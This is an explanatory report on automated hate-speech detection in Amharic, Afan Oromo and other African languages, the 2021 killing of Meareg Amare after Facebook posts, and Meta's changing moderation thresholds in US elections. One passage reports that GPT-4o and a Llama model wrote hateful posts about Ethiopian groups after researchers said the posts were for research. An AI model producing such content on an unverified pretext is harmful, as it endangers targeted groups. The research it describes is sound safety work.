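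A platform could discount reports from accounts that always report the same posts within minutes of each other, or give more weight to people whose earlier reports reviewers upheld. But an organised group can build up a good record by reporting obvious spam first.

Chala argues that the damage from a reporting campaign may outlast a single removal, because platforms use reports to rate accounts and retrain classifiers. If posts removed after a campaign become training examples of hate, the classifier learns to treat the vocabulary of the people targeted as hateful. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The interviews record what people believe happened to them, and a page owner can see that a post is gone but not who reported it. Chala did not measure how many posts were removed because of such campaigns.

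The same reporting tools depend on volunteers who use them in good faith. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, translates the platforms' rules into Amharic and Afan Oromo and teaches people how to report. Most interviewees do this kind of work unpaid and without the counselling that iHub offered its monitors in 2013.

### AfriHate: native speakers label 15 languages

The strongest Amharic result in the audit was based on AfriHate, a collection of tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali, Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Zulu and Nigerian Pidgin. Twitter's data service could search by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya, so Muhammad and colleagues searched for tweets in the others by keyword, hashtag, account and location. They got many of the keywords from native speakers, and asked social media influencers to have their followers send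 in abusive terms anonymously.

Keywords did not reliably identify hateful tweets. *Aboki* is Hausa for "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it returned mostly harmless tweets. For eight languages where hateful tweets were too rare, annotators first picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive, and other annotators then labelled them.

Three or four trained native speakers judged each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided. One native speaker per language checked their work. The annotators also recorded whether each hateful tweet targeted an ethnic group, a political one, a gender, a religion, a disability or something else. In Oromo, about two thirds of the hateful tweets had a political target. A model trained on these labels will learn to detect attacks on party supporters, which matters during a campaign. But many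 of those attacks would not have counted as hate speech under Twitter's policy or Kenya's law.

Muhammad and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on all the languages together and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), which they gave 20 labelled examples. The table covers nine of the languages. Agreement is a kappa score, as before, and the last two columns are F1 scores on hateful tweets only.

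| Language | Hateful tweets | Agreement | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 251 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 343 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Somali | 388 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
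| Yoruba | 150 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning worked well in every language with more than 2,000 hateful tweets. It hardly worked at all in Yoruba, which had 150, and GPT-4o did much better there because it relies less on local training data. Fine-tuning also worked well in Igbo despite its smaller number of hateful tweets, perhaps because a few recurring phrases made them easy to recognise. The scores for languages with few hateful tweets are rough estimates. All the scores come from collections with a high share of hateful tweets (45% in Amharic, for example), so precision on an ordinary stream of tweets would be far lower.

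The language models did much better when given examples. Across the 15 languages, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from about 62 without examples to about 71 with 20. Its score rose from 46 to 60 in Tigrinya and from 74 to 85 in Swahili. Llama 3.1 went from 37 to 57, with most of the gain coming from the first five examples. This helps small monitoring groups, since someone who knows the language can write five examples in a few minutes.

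Muhammad and colleagues oppose using models built on their data to remove content automatically, citing the high risk of false positives. They ask that native or near-native speakers check the output.

### Why hateful meaning escapes a classifier

A fine-tuned classifier learns in two stages. It first learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text which words tend to occur together. It then learns from several thousand labelled posts which patterns go with the label "hate". Both stages favour fixed, frequent expressions such as slurs.

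According to Chala, hate in Amharic and Afan Oromo often has no explicit marker. Writers rely on proverbs, religious phrases, sarcasm, hints and nicknames for groups that change as events do. In an invented example, a post reads "The guests have eaten well, and it is time they found the door." The words are polite, but in a town where one group regards another as settlers, a local reader may take them as a call for eviction. To make that connection, a classifier would need to have been trained on a labelled example of the proverb from a similar quarrel. Classifiers are most likely to miss the newest terms, which are often the ones in use during a crisis, because a collection that ends in 2023 cannot include a nickname that appeared in 2025.

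A classifier can also flag harmless posts because of ordinary words. If it has learned that a group's name occurs mostly in hateful posts, it may flag a news report about that group.

Hate speech that mixes languages is also harder to detect. In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested GPT-4o on comments written only in English and on comments that mixed English with Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya. It caught 86% of the hateful comments in English and 15% of the hateful mixed ones. The mixed comments may also have been subtler, so the language may not account for the whole drop, but mixing languages still looks like an easy way to avoid detection. Mixed posts can also be mishandled before they reach a classifier, because many pipelines first identify the language to choose a model. Muhammad and colleagues found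 existing language identification tools so inaccurate on African social media posts that they built their own.

A shortage of text is responsible for much of this. Tigrinya has about 10 million speakers, yet *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) describes it as having minimal datasets, tools and models. A language model trained on little Tigrinya text breaks Tigrinya words into short fragments that carry almost no meaning. Training it on more labelled tweets helps it recognise hate, but can't replace the larger body of text it needs to learn the language.

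### Do newer models close the gap?

Large language models are trained on far more text in every language, and they can follow a written definition. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five model families on 1,000 comments per language, half of them hateful, from TikTok and YouTube videos of Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets. They gave each model six labelled examples first. GPT-4o was right about 88% of the time in plain English and 50% in Amharic, which is no better than chance. It caught 21% of the hateful comments in Amharic and 8% in Afan Oromo.

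A small Mistral model had the best F1 in Amharic, 0.67. It caught every hateful comment by flagging about 986 of the 1,000 comments. A program that flagged every comment would also have scored 0.67.

Some of the results are worse than chance. Qwen-7B, a small model, was right on only 36.5% of the Tigrinya comments. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 59% of the harmless comments and 32% of the hateful ones. A model that could not read Tigrinya would have flagged both at about the same rate. Perhaps many of the harmless comments were heated arguments full of alarming words, or perhaps something in the set-up misled the models. Either way, the low scores are partly due to the test itself.

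These results also differ from those in AfriHate, where the same GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.68 on hateful tweets in Amharic and 0.73 in Oromo. Muhammad and colleagues found much of their material by searching for hateful words, so the hate in it was probably more explicit, and they gave the model more examples. Comments under a video often make sense only to someone who has watched it, and the models were not given the videos. An election monitor will see both kinds of post, so neither set of scores would reliably predict how well a model would perform.

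Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026) use their findings in *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* to call for changes to Ethiopia's national AI policy, including better coverage of the country's languages. They also warn that the same models readily write hate speech. In the 2025 test, all five models they tried produced hateful posts in English about Ethiopian groups. GPT-4o and a Llama model hesitated, but complied after the researchers said the posts were for research.

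*Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (Hartman and Törnberg 2026, first published in 2025) tested two versions of GPT-4o on spotting attacks on opponents in election posts. On tweets from the 2018 US Senate races, the better version agreed with the human labels more closely (0.86) than human coders had agreed with each other (0.79). The models also did about as well as native speakers on party posts from European Parliament campaigns, across ten languages in all. Labelling 18 million tweets with the cheaper version cost $156.

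The European part of the test is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 65 of the 2,043 British posts attacked anyone under the coders' strict definition, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 96.8% of the time. The cheaper model was right 96.3% of the time. Only one person coded the posts in each country, so the test could not measure how often two readers from the same country would have agreed. All ten languages are European, and the models did worst in Hungarian. Oromo has much less text online than Hungarian, so they may do worse still in Oromo. Spotting criticism of a named rival is also easier than recognising a threat in a proverb. The clearest lesson for monitors is that the wording of the prompt matters. When the researchers rewrote it to fit the stricter definition, the larger model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95%.

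Different systems can also disagree about the same text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined 125 groups with standard insults and threats to generate over 1.3 million English sentences, then ran them through seven systems. For the same hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's moderation tool gave an average score of 0.94 and OpenAI's gave 0.42. Companies use different scoring scales, so setting a suitable threshold for each system would remove some of this disagreement. But the systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about ideology, education and class. The choice of supplier therefore matters most for political insults, which are common during elections. A monitor who can afford two systems could prioritise the posts on which they disagree for human review.

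Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and those of late 2026 very probably read Amharic and Afan Oromo much better, though how much better is uncertain. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and several older classifiers on eight languages, none of them Ethiopian, and found performance especially poor in the non-European ones. They also estimated that Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to reduce users' exposure to hate by a similar amount, partly because the software ranked Arabic posts less accurately. Chala has put the labelled posts and the code online, so running a current model on the 838 posts would be a quick and inexpensive way to measure the improvement for Ethiopia. Estimating how many false alarms to expect would still require a fresh sample of ordinary posts.

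### From a score to a person

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a Nigerian experiment that made careful use of an imperfect classifier to find users who spread ethnic hate. The researchers counted a post as ethnic hate only if a model trained on Nigerian posts scored it above 0.9 and a second model identified one of eight Nigerian communities as the target. To be selected, a user had to have posted, shared or liked at least two such posts in 19 months. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 selected users and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths.

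Requiring two posts prevents users from being selected over a single quotation or misread joke. It does not protect counter-speakers, who regularly quote hate speech. Being wrong about one user in five does little harm if the only consequence is an unwanted message from a celebrity.

Getu (2026), an opinion column in the newspaper Addis Fortune, reports that the Ethiopian Media Authority announced it would use AI to tighten its monitoring of hate speech and fake news, a task the country's hate speech law gives it. Suppose the Authority used a classifier as good as the best Amharic one in Chala's audit and passed its flags directly to investigators. 47% of the posts it scanned would have to be hateful for 80% of the flags to be correct, which is the level suggested earlier for giving a name to the police.

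## The killing of Meareg Amare after his address was posted

On 3 November 2021 a group of men shot dead Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in Bahir Dar, a city in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October the anonymous owners of a Facebook page had published his photograph, workplace and the area where he lived, and falsely accused him of serious crimes.

This was a wartime killing rather than election violence, and it came more than four months after Ethiopia voted in June. Federal forces had been fighting the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) for a year, and the war had spread into Amhara. The case matters to election monitors because it is a well-documented example of an accusation posted with a location, a combination that monitors also receive in citizens' reports and sometimes put on public maps. Unlike the misses in Chala's audit, people found these posts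 and reported them to Facebook weeks before the killing.

### Twenty-five days

The fullest account is Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). Amnesty is not neutral, because it has a formal role in the lawsuit against Meta and one of the people suing worked for it.

On 9 October the owners of "BDU Staff", a page with over 50,000 followers, posted Meareg's picture. They wrote that he was "hiding" at Bahir Dar University, where he taught, and that he had carried out "abuses". They also wrote, according to the website Tghat, "He is a Tigrayan." The next day they posted his photograph again, named his neighbourhood and claimed that he had helped to massacre people, assisted TPLF raids and stolen huge sums of money.

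Some of his students defended him in the comments, but most commenters demanded revenge. His son, Abrham Meareg, remembers people asking why anyone was wasting time on Facebook instead of going to the professor's house.

A friend alerted Abrham, who reported the posts repeatedly from 14 October under different categories. Meta also had "trusted partners" in Ethiopia, local organisations with a special channel for reporting dangerous content. Partners flagged the posts through that channel and raised them in two video meetings in October. By their account, Meta agreed only to monitor the posts. One partner told Business Insider that Meta's staff had said, "We are not arbiters of the truth."

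On 3 November the men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him in the legs and chest. According to the lawsuit, he lay in the street for seven hours while they threatened to shoot anyone who helped him. Meta first replied to Abrham on 11 November, eight days after the killing. Abrham says one of the posts stayed online until December 2022.

### What is established and what the family alleges

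There is good evidence for the posts, their dates and the killing, but accounts differ on how precisely the posts gave Meareg's location. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), a statement from one of the parties suing Meta, refers to a "home address". So does Goldberg's *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (2026), which is based on an interview with Abrham. Amnesty mentions only the neighbourhood. The difference may not have mattered, since the men followed Meareg from work and needed to know only what he looked like and where he worked.

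Katiba Institute also says that posts called for his murder. In Amnesty's more detailed account, the calls for violence came in the comments.

The evidence that the killers acted because of the posts is second-hand, and no court has yet tested it. Neighbours told Abrham, who was not there, that the men kept referring to the Facebook post. Police told Meareg's widow, Nigist Hailu, that the attackers had called him "junta". Commenters on the page had used that word, but so had the prime minister, and by then it was a common insult for Tigrayans, so it suggests an ethnic motive more than it shows that the men had read the page. Garowe Online's *How death of Tigrayan scholar could force Facebook to pay $2 billion* mentions unconfirmed reports that armed police had looked for Meareg at his home and university after the post spread. If they did, the accusation had reached the state as well as the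 killers.

Nobody can prove that deleting the posts would have saved him. In Addis Standard's *How killing of Ethiopian professor unfolded, led to $2bn lawsuit against Meta*, Rosa Curling of Foxglove, which supports the lawsuit, says she firmly believes he would still be alive if they had been deleted. But the posts had been up for four or five days when Abrham first reported them, and anyone could have copied them. Removal would have stopped new readers from finding them during the 20 days before he was killed. A direct warning to the family might have done more. Meareg and his wife had been staying in Addis Ababa, and when they returned to Bahir Dar they found that neighbours who had been friendly now avoided them.

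Amnesty describes a similar case in which the link between the posts and the killing is weaker. In December 2020 a Facebook news page listed nine people in a town in the Oromia region, with their occupations, and accused them of helping an armed group to prepare a massacre. Readers were asked to pass the list to the intelligence service and the regional police. One of the nine was Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman, who knew about the posts but did not take them seriously. Militiamen killed him and his son Dawit in late 2022, and relatives say the killers repeated the accusations. But this was about two years after the posts, and the killers could have heard the same rumour elsewhere.

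### Harmless details that become dangerous together

The posts about Meareg would probably have scored low on a test for hateful words, because most of what they contained is common on Facebook.

| Detail | In the posts about Meareg | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| A private person | His name and photograph | A birthday greeting |
| The person's group | "He is a Tigrayan" | A short biography |
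| An accusation | Massacre, theft, helping the enemy | A news story about a trial |
| A location | His university and neighbourhood | A job advertisement |
| Readers urging action | Comments about going to his house | Fans telling a team to "go and get them" |

The accusation gave readers a reason to attack, his ethnicity made the accusation believable to people at war with the TPLF, and his location made an attack possible. Because the danger came from the combination, a detector has to check that all these details concern the same person. A current language model can do this if someone describes the pattern to it. This should be easier than interpreting a proverb, because a name, a crime and a workplace usually appear in plain words, though the model still has to read Amharic well.

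Software would have to connect the two posts through the name or the photograph, because the owners of the page gave the workplace on one day and the neighbourhood on the next. It would also have to check the comments and score the post again as they arrived, since a post can become more dangerous after it passes its first check. Somebody with local knowledge has to tell the system which groups are under suspicion, because a line identifying a professor as Tigrayan meant something different in Bahir Dar in October 2021 from what it would have meant ten years earlier.

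An invented example shows why the combination is more useful than any single detail. Suppose that, of 100,000 posts, 3,000 name a private person and a place, 2,000 accuse someone of a serious crime, and 50 do both about the same person. If the only posts that put somebody in danger are five of those 50, a reviewer could find them all by reading 50 posts instead of 2,000 or 3,000.

| Rule | Posts flagged | Precision |
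|---|---|---|
| Person and place | 3,000 | 0.17% |
| Accusation | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Both | 50 | 10% |

Only the combined rule meets the 2% threshold suggested earlier for human review. It also leaves few enough posts to review carefully, since ten minutes on each would take a little over eight hours.

The other 45 flags would include police appeals, court reports and investigations by human rights groups. During an election they would also include truthful complaints about officials, such as one naming a returning officer who changed the figures at a particular school. Deleting all 50 would therefore protect some corrupt people. A platform could instead stop recommending a flagged post for a day, ask its author to remove the location, and have someone local contact the person accused. None of these steps requires a decision about whether the accusation is true. The reply that Meta was not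 an arbiter of truth was therefore irrelevant, because publishing Meareg's whereabouts to people who wanted to kill him would have been just as dangerous if he had been guilty of everything on the page.

### What Meta had in place

Before the June 2021 election, Meta completed a human rights impact assessment for Ethiopia and took measures against harmful posts, misinformation and images shown out of context. It described these in a blog post but did not publish the full assessment. A spokesperson quoted in VICE's *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia* said that over two years the company had added reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya and improved its automatic detection.

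Internal documents leaked by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen show that in 2020 the company had no automatic detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. A 2021 document put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated the company's capacity to respond at zero out of three. Before the election, an employee acknowledged a lack of "human review capacity". Users' reports could not make up for this. Among the countries Meta considered at risk, Ethiopia had the lowest share of users who finished the reports they started. The reporting screens were confusing, and support in local languages was poor.

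The public statement and the documents may be consistent, since a company can cover four languages with very few people. Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, employed about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, a country of 117 million, and they worked in three of the four languages. Moderators who later sued Sama and Meta said that managers expected a decision on each item within 50 to 55 seconds. That is too little time to find out whether a post could endanger a man in Bahir Dar.

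Meta had a working Amharic classifier by July 2021. That month it flagged a post accusing Tigrayan civilians of helping the TPLF to kill and rape people in the town of Raya Kobo. Two Amharic-speaking moderators agreed that the post broke the rules, but in August Meta decided they were wrong and restored it. The Oversight Board later found that the post violated Meta's policy on violence and incitement.

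Meta announced further measures on 9 November, six days after Meareg's death. One limited the spread of posts that had already passed through more than two people. This would have done little to limit the posts on BDU Staff, whose owners could reach 50,000 followers directly.

The automatic checks still had serious gaps the following year. Global Witness told Meta that Facebook had approved its test advertisements for Ethiopia. A week after Meta replied, the group submitted two more in Amharic, and Facebook approved those too, according to *Facebook fails again to detect hate speech in ads*, an Associated Press report in East Idaho News.

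### The case against the recommendation system

Abrham sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher who had faced threats on Facebook over his work for Amnesty, and Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They chose Kenya because moderators there handled Ethiopian posts.

The petitioners' main argument is that Meta helped to cause the violence by recommending shocking or violent posts. Users wrote the posts, but Meta's software decides which posts to show people and in what order. It favours posts that attract reactions, and shocking or violent posts attract many.

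A leaked document, probably from 2020, gives some idea of how the ranking worked. A comment was worth 15 points, a reshare 1.5 and an "angry" reaction nothing. Some comments, such as those of a single character, did not count, but Amnesty found no rule excluding calls for violence. Under this system, a student who commented that Meareg was a good teacher would have pushed the post up the ranking as much as someone calling for his death.

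This shows how the software could have spread the posts, but not that it did. The weights may have changed by October 2021, and they were only part of the ranking. Only Meta's records could show how many people saw the posts because Facebook recommended them. If most readers already followed the page, the argument that recommendations spread the posts would be weaker, and the failure to act on reports would matter more.

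According to the ruling as published by the legal database CYRILLA, the petitioners also argue that Meta violated the Kenyan constitution by allowing *doxing*, the publication of private details that expose a person. This claim is narrower and does not depend on ranking. If it succeeds, publishing someone's location could be unlawful even if the post contained no hate speech.

The petitioners want an apology, more moderators, and changes to the software so that it demotes death threats and doxing. They also want a fund for victims, provisionally 250 billion Kenyan shillings (about $2 billion) for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion for harm from sponsored ones.

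Meta says publicly that its rules ban hate speech and incitement, and that it invests heavily in finding and removing them. In court it has mostly argued that the case does not belong in Kenya. Its reasons, according to Columbia University's case database, Global Freedom of Expression, were that the harm occurred outside the country to people who were not Kenyan, that Meta had no staff in Kenya, that its contract for moderation in Nairobi ended in March 2023, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in the United States.

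On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's request to dismiss the case. It held that it had jurisdiction over the alleged violations and that a trial was needed to settle disputed facts, such as how far Meta's decisions were connected to Kenya. It also asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges because the case raises new questions, including whether a company can be liable when its AI systems amplify harmful content. The court did not decide whether Meta was responsible for Meareg's death.

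The next hearing, due on 12 November 2026, was to deal with Meta's objections to new evidence that the petitioners want to add, according to Gathimba (2026) in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. No news outlet appears to have reported the outcome by early December. The dispute over evidence will not settle whether Meta is liable, and the court has yet to hear the main case almost four years after Abrham sued.

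## Meta's filters for calls to violence in US elections, 2020 to 2026

In Ethiopia, Meta had too few moderators and, for years, no software that could read the main languages. It had far more of both in the United States, where its mistakes depended more on how certain it had to be before acting and on which rules its filters enforced. The company has changed both settings several times. It tightened its controls around the presidential election of November 2020, relaxed some after the vote, and tightened them again when a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In January 2025 it loosened them for most of its rules, and the midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections under the new settings.

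### Emergency measures in 2020

Facebook, now Meta, prepared temporary limits for the 2020 election that its staff called "break the glass" measures. Several of its limits that year slowed the growth of groups. After groups opposed to COVID-19 quarantines spread rapidly, it barred users from inviting more than 100 people a day to a group. After the vote, it also limited some users who were adding new friends to new groups to 30 additions an hour.

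Stricter moderation cut users' exposure to misinformation by 72% before the 2020 vote, according to research by Magdalena Wojcieszak of the University of California, Davis, cited in Christopher's Los Angeles Times article *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (November 2026). The moderation did not change users' political attitudes or make them less polarised. The research concerned misinformation, so it doesn't show how many calls to violence the measures stopped.

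Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents about Ethiopia, said in a 2021 television interview that Facebook turned the measures off after the election. The company replied that it had adjusted them as the signals changed and had kept some until February. In either case, the dangerous period came after the date the measures were designed for. Kenya's violence in 2007 also followed the announcement of the result, so monitors who plan to scale back after polling day are probably doing so too early.

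### A movement made of permitted posts

"Stop the Steal" was the slogan of Donald Trump's supporters who falsely believed he had lost the 2020 election because of fraud. They gathered under the slogan on Facebook within hours of the polls closing, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). Facebook staff wrote an internal review of what followed, and BuzzFeed News published the full text in 2021.

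According to the review, the first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. Its comments contained so much hate and incitement that Facebook shut it down. New groups quickly replaced it, and at their peak they made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on the platform. Facebook judged each group separately and removed it only after enough violations. It could seldom act on individual posts and comments because most broke no rule when read alone.

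Suppose a filter removes only comments that it scores as at least 90% likely to be incitement, and a group has 1,000 comments that each score 10%. The filter removes none of them. If the scores are accurate, about 100 of those comments are incitement, so a reviewer who looked at the whole group could be almost sure that it had a serious problem. The review describes tools that added up signals in this way and found far more hate and incitement in Stop the Steal groups than in the average group about civic affairs.

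The groups' growth was another signal that could not be seen in any single post. Two thirds of new members came through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of those invitations. The largest group had 137 "super-inviters" with 500 invitees each, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. The cap of 100 invitations a day did little to stop them, since anyone could invite 500 people in five days without exceeding it.

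Facebook staff could not tell at the time whether they were watching a coordinated campaign or frightened people exercising their right to free expression. Most of the administrators were real people using their own accounts, but the company's rules on coordination were aimed at fake accounts. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that this focus held Facebook back from acting early against real users. The rules also treated Stop the Steal and the later slogan "Storm the Capitol" differently, so staff could not count violations towards a common total.

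Judging people by their network also produces false positives. According to the review, a movement for democracy or human rights may also grow through mass invitations, and 82% of the inviters in this case had invited fewer than ten people. To map the movement, staff started with users who posted the most election-denying language and added the people they interacted with. Members of this network posted 31% more violence and incitement than the wider community around them, and the best-connected members posted 98% more. Even a doubled rate is weak evidence about one person if the ordinary rate is low. It would justify slowing that person's invitations, which would barely affect an innocent user, but it would be a poor reason for a ban and an even worse one for a police file.

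Facebook tried the gentler approach on the Patriot Party, a rival movement of Trump supporters who thought Stop the Steal had achieved too little. When it closed a group, it limited the other groups that members then joined in large numbers. It also temporarily restricted the members who posted and invited others most. The Patriot Party stayed much smaller than Stop the Steal, and the review credits these measures. But the party emerged after the attack on the Capitol, when Facebook had already banned Trump and the police were arresting rioters, which may also have kept it small. The staff planned to test their methods on cases in Myanmar and in Ethiopia, where Meareg Amare was killed later that year.

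### Warnings that agencies already had

Some of the planning was easy to see. Accountable Tech's *January 6th An Insurrection Fueled by Facebook*, a compilation by advocacy groups, lists a flyer that several Republican organisations posted for "Operation Occupy the Capitol", and dozens of local party groups that used Facebook to arrange bus trips to Washington. Media Matters, one of the groups behind the compilation, points out that an armed crowd had gone to the home of Michigan's secretary of state in December. A bus trip to a rally is lawful, and most passengers presumably meant only to protest, but the flyer and the armed crowd gave reason to look more closely at the rest of the planning.

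The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reported in 2022 that all ten agencies it interviewed had known from public sources about events planned for 6 January 2021. Seven had known of posts about possible violence that day. In 2023 it found that the FBI and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had not consistently followed their own procedures for processing tips, so some information never reached the agencies guarding the Capitol. Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, told a congressional committee that it had referred violent posts to the FBI more than 50 times in the weeks before the attack.

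A more sensitive filter at Facebook would have sent more flags to agencies already failing to process the ones they had. It is unclear whether another warning would have changed the preparations. The lack of a working process for turning tips into decisions was at least as serious a weakness as the missed posts.

### The change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would scale back enforcement to make fewer mistakes. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Meta's filters had until then scanned for any violation of its rules, but would now focus on illegal content and "high-severity violations". For less serious violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to complain. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

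Meta simultaneously removed some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, cut the number of rules that its software enforced without waiting for a user report, and raised the score a post needed before the software removed it. The company's announcement gave terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as examples of severe violations, so it was unclear how the filters would treat a threat against a candidate. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) lists violence and incitement among the areas where Meta scaled back.

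The case for the change rests on the number of mistakes. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten may have broken no rule. The estimate left out large spam campaigns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had long criticised such errors, welcomed Meta's plans to rely less on automated flagging and to hire more staff for appeals. But it condemned how selectively Meta had loosened its rules, especially on anti-LGBTQ speech.

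Christopher quotes Olivier Boutin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, on the choice between a filter that catches 95% of hateful speech and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts, and a stricter one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%. Boutin says there is no right answer, but there is one if we specify how common hateful posts are and how the harm of missing one compares with the harm of removing a harmless post. Among 100,000 posts of which 1% are hateful, the stricter filter catches 40 more hateful posts and wrongly removes 3,960 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra catch. If only 0.1% are hateful, it wrongly removes 999 more for each extra catch. The stricter filter is worth using for automatic removal only if leaving up one hateful post does more harm than wrongly removing that many harmless ones, which is hard to believe for insults but easier for a credible threat to kill somebody.

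Relying on user reports can miss dangerous posts in groups where everyone agrees, because members are unlikely to complain. Stop the Steal grew in such groups. Reports from outsiders may not help either. Christopher cites an April 2026 study published by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, that found Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the flagged hateful and extremist content from white supremacist and neo-Nazi accounts.

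In March 2026 Meta also moved away from the lesson of its own review. Since October 2020 it had removed groups and pages devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory even when their posts contained no violence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would now remove QAnon and Antifa content only when the content itself contains signs of a threat. This protects people who merely hold odd beliefs, but removal again depends on the wording of each post.

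### What Meta's own figures show

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. Meta later began to publish the precision of its removals worldwide.

| Period | Correct removals | Views of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 80–90% (rough estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
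| January–March 2025 | not published | about 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | over 90% Facebook, over 87% Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | little change, apart from a brief fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | about 91% Facebook, 92% Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta could make fewer mistakes without its software becoming more accurate, simply by removing less content. If 150 of 1,000 removals were wrong, 500 removals with the same error rate would include 75 wrong ones, and Meta could truthfully say that it had halved its mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the numbers look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals of hateful content dropped to their lowest level since 2018.

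The larger reduction in mistakes, 75%, is harder to explain by fewer removals alone. With 500 removals instead of 1,000, a 75% reduction would leave about 37 mistakes, or 7.5% of removals, compared with 15% before. So if removals halved, precision must have improved too, which is consistent with the worldwide figures for 2026. A higher threshold would both reduce removals and improve precision.

Meta still removes a lot of content by mistake. The company said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted. The Post Millennial gives Meta's count for the quarter as 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day in total. Late in 2025, a software fault briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

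Meta also argues that users did not see more harmful material. It measures this by *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most areas after the change. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content about tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. The second category mostly covers disturbing images, not threats. At different times, Meta attributed the rises to more people sharing such material, its effort to avoid mistakes, new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and world events.

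If retraining reviewers can change the prevalence figure, comparisons across several years are unreliable. Meta said in March 2026 that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, which may shift the figure again. Prevalence is also a poor guide to threats because it measures the share of views. A comment telling a congresswoman that somebody will come to her house barely affects prevalence if it gets twenty views among billions, even if she sees it.

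### Eight million comments to members of Congress

WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm. CCDH chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta changed its speech rules, and used AI to find those that broke Meta's current rules.

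| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times |

Using the same rules for both periods was sound, because a looser definition would have hidden part of any rise. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", but this covers hate speech rather than threats, and it compares months that mostly came after the change. Meta also deleted many of the comments cited in the report hours before publication, which suggests that its staff agreed with the report about them.

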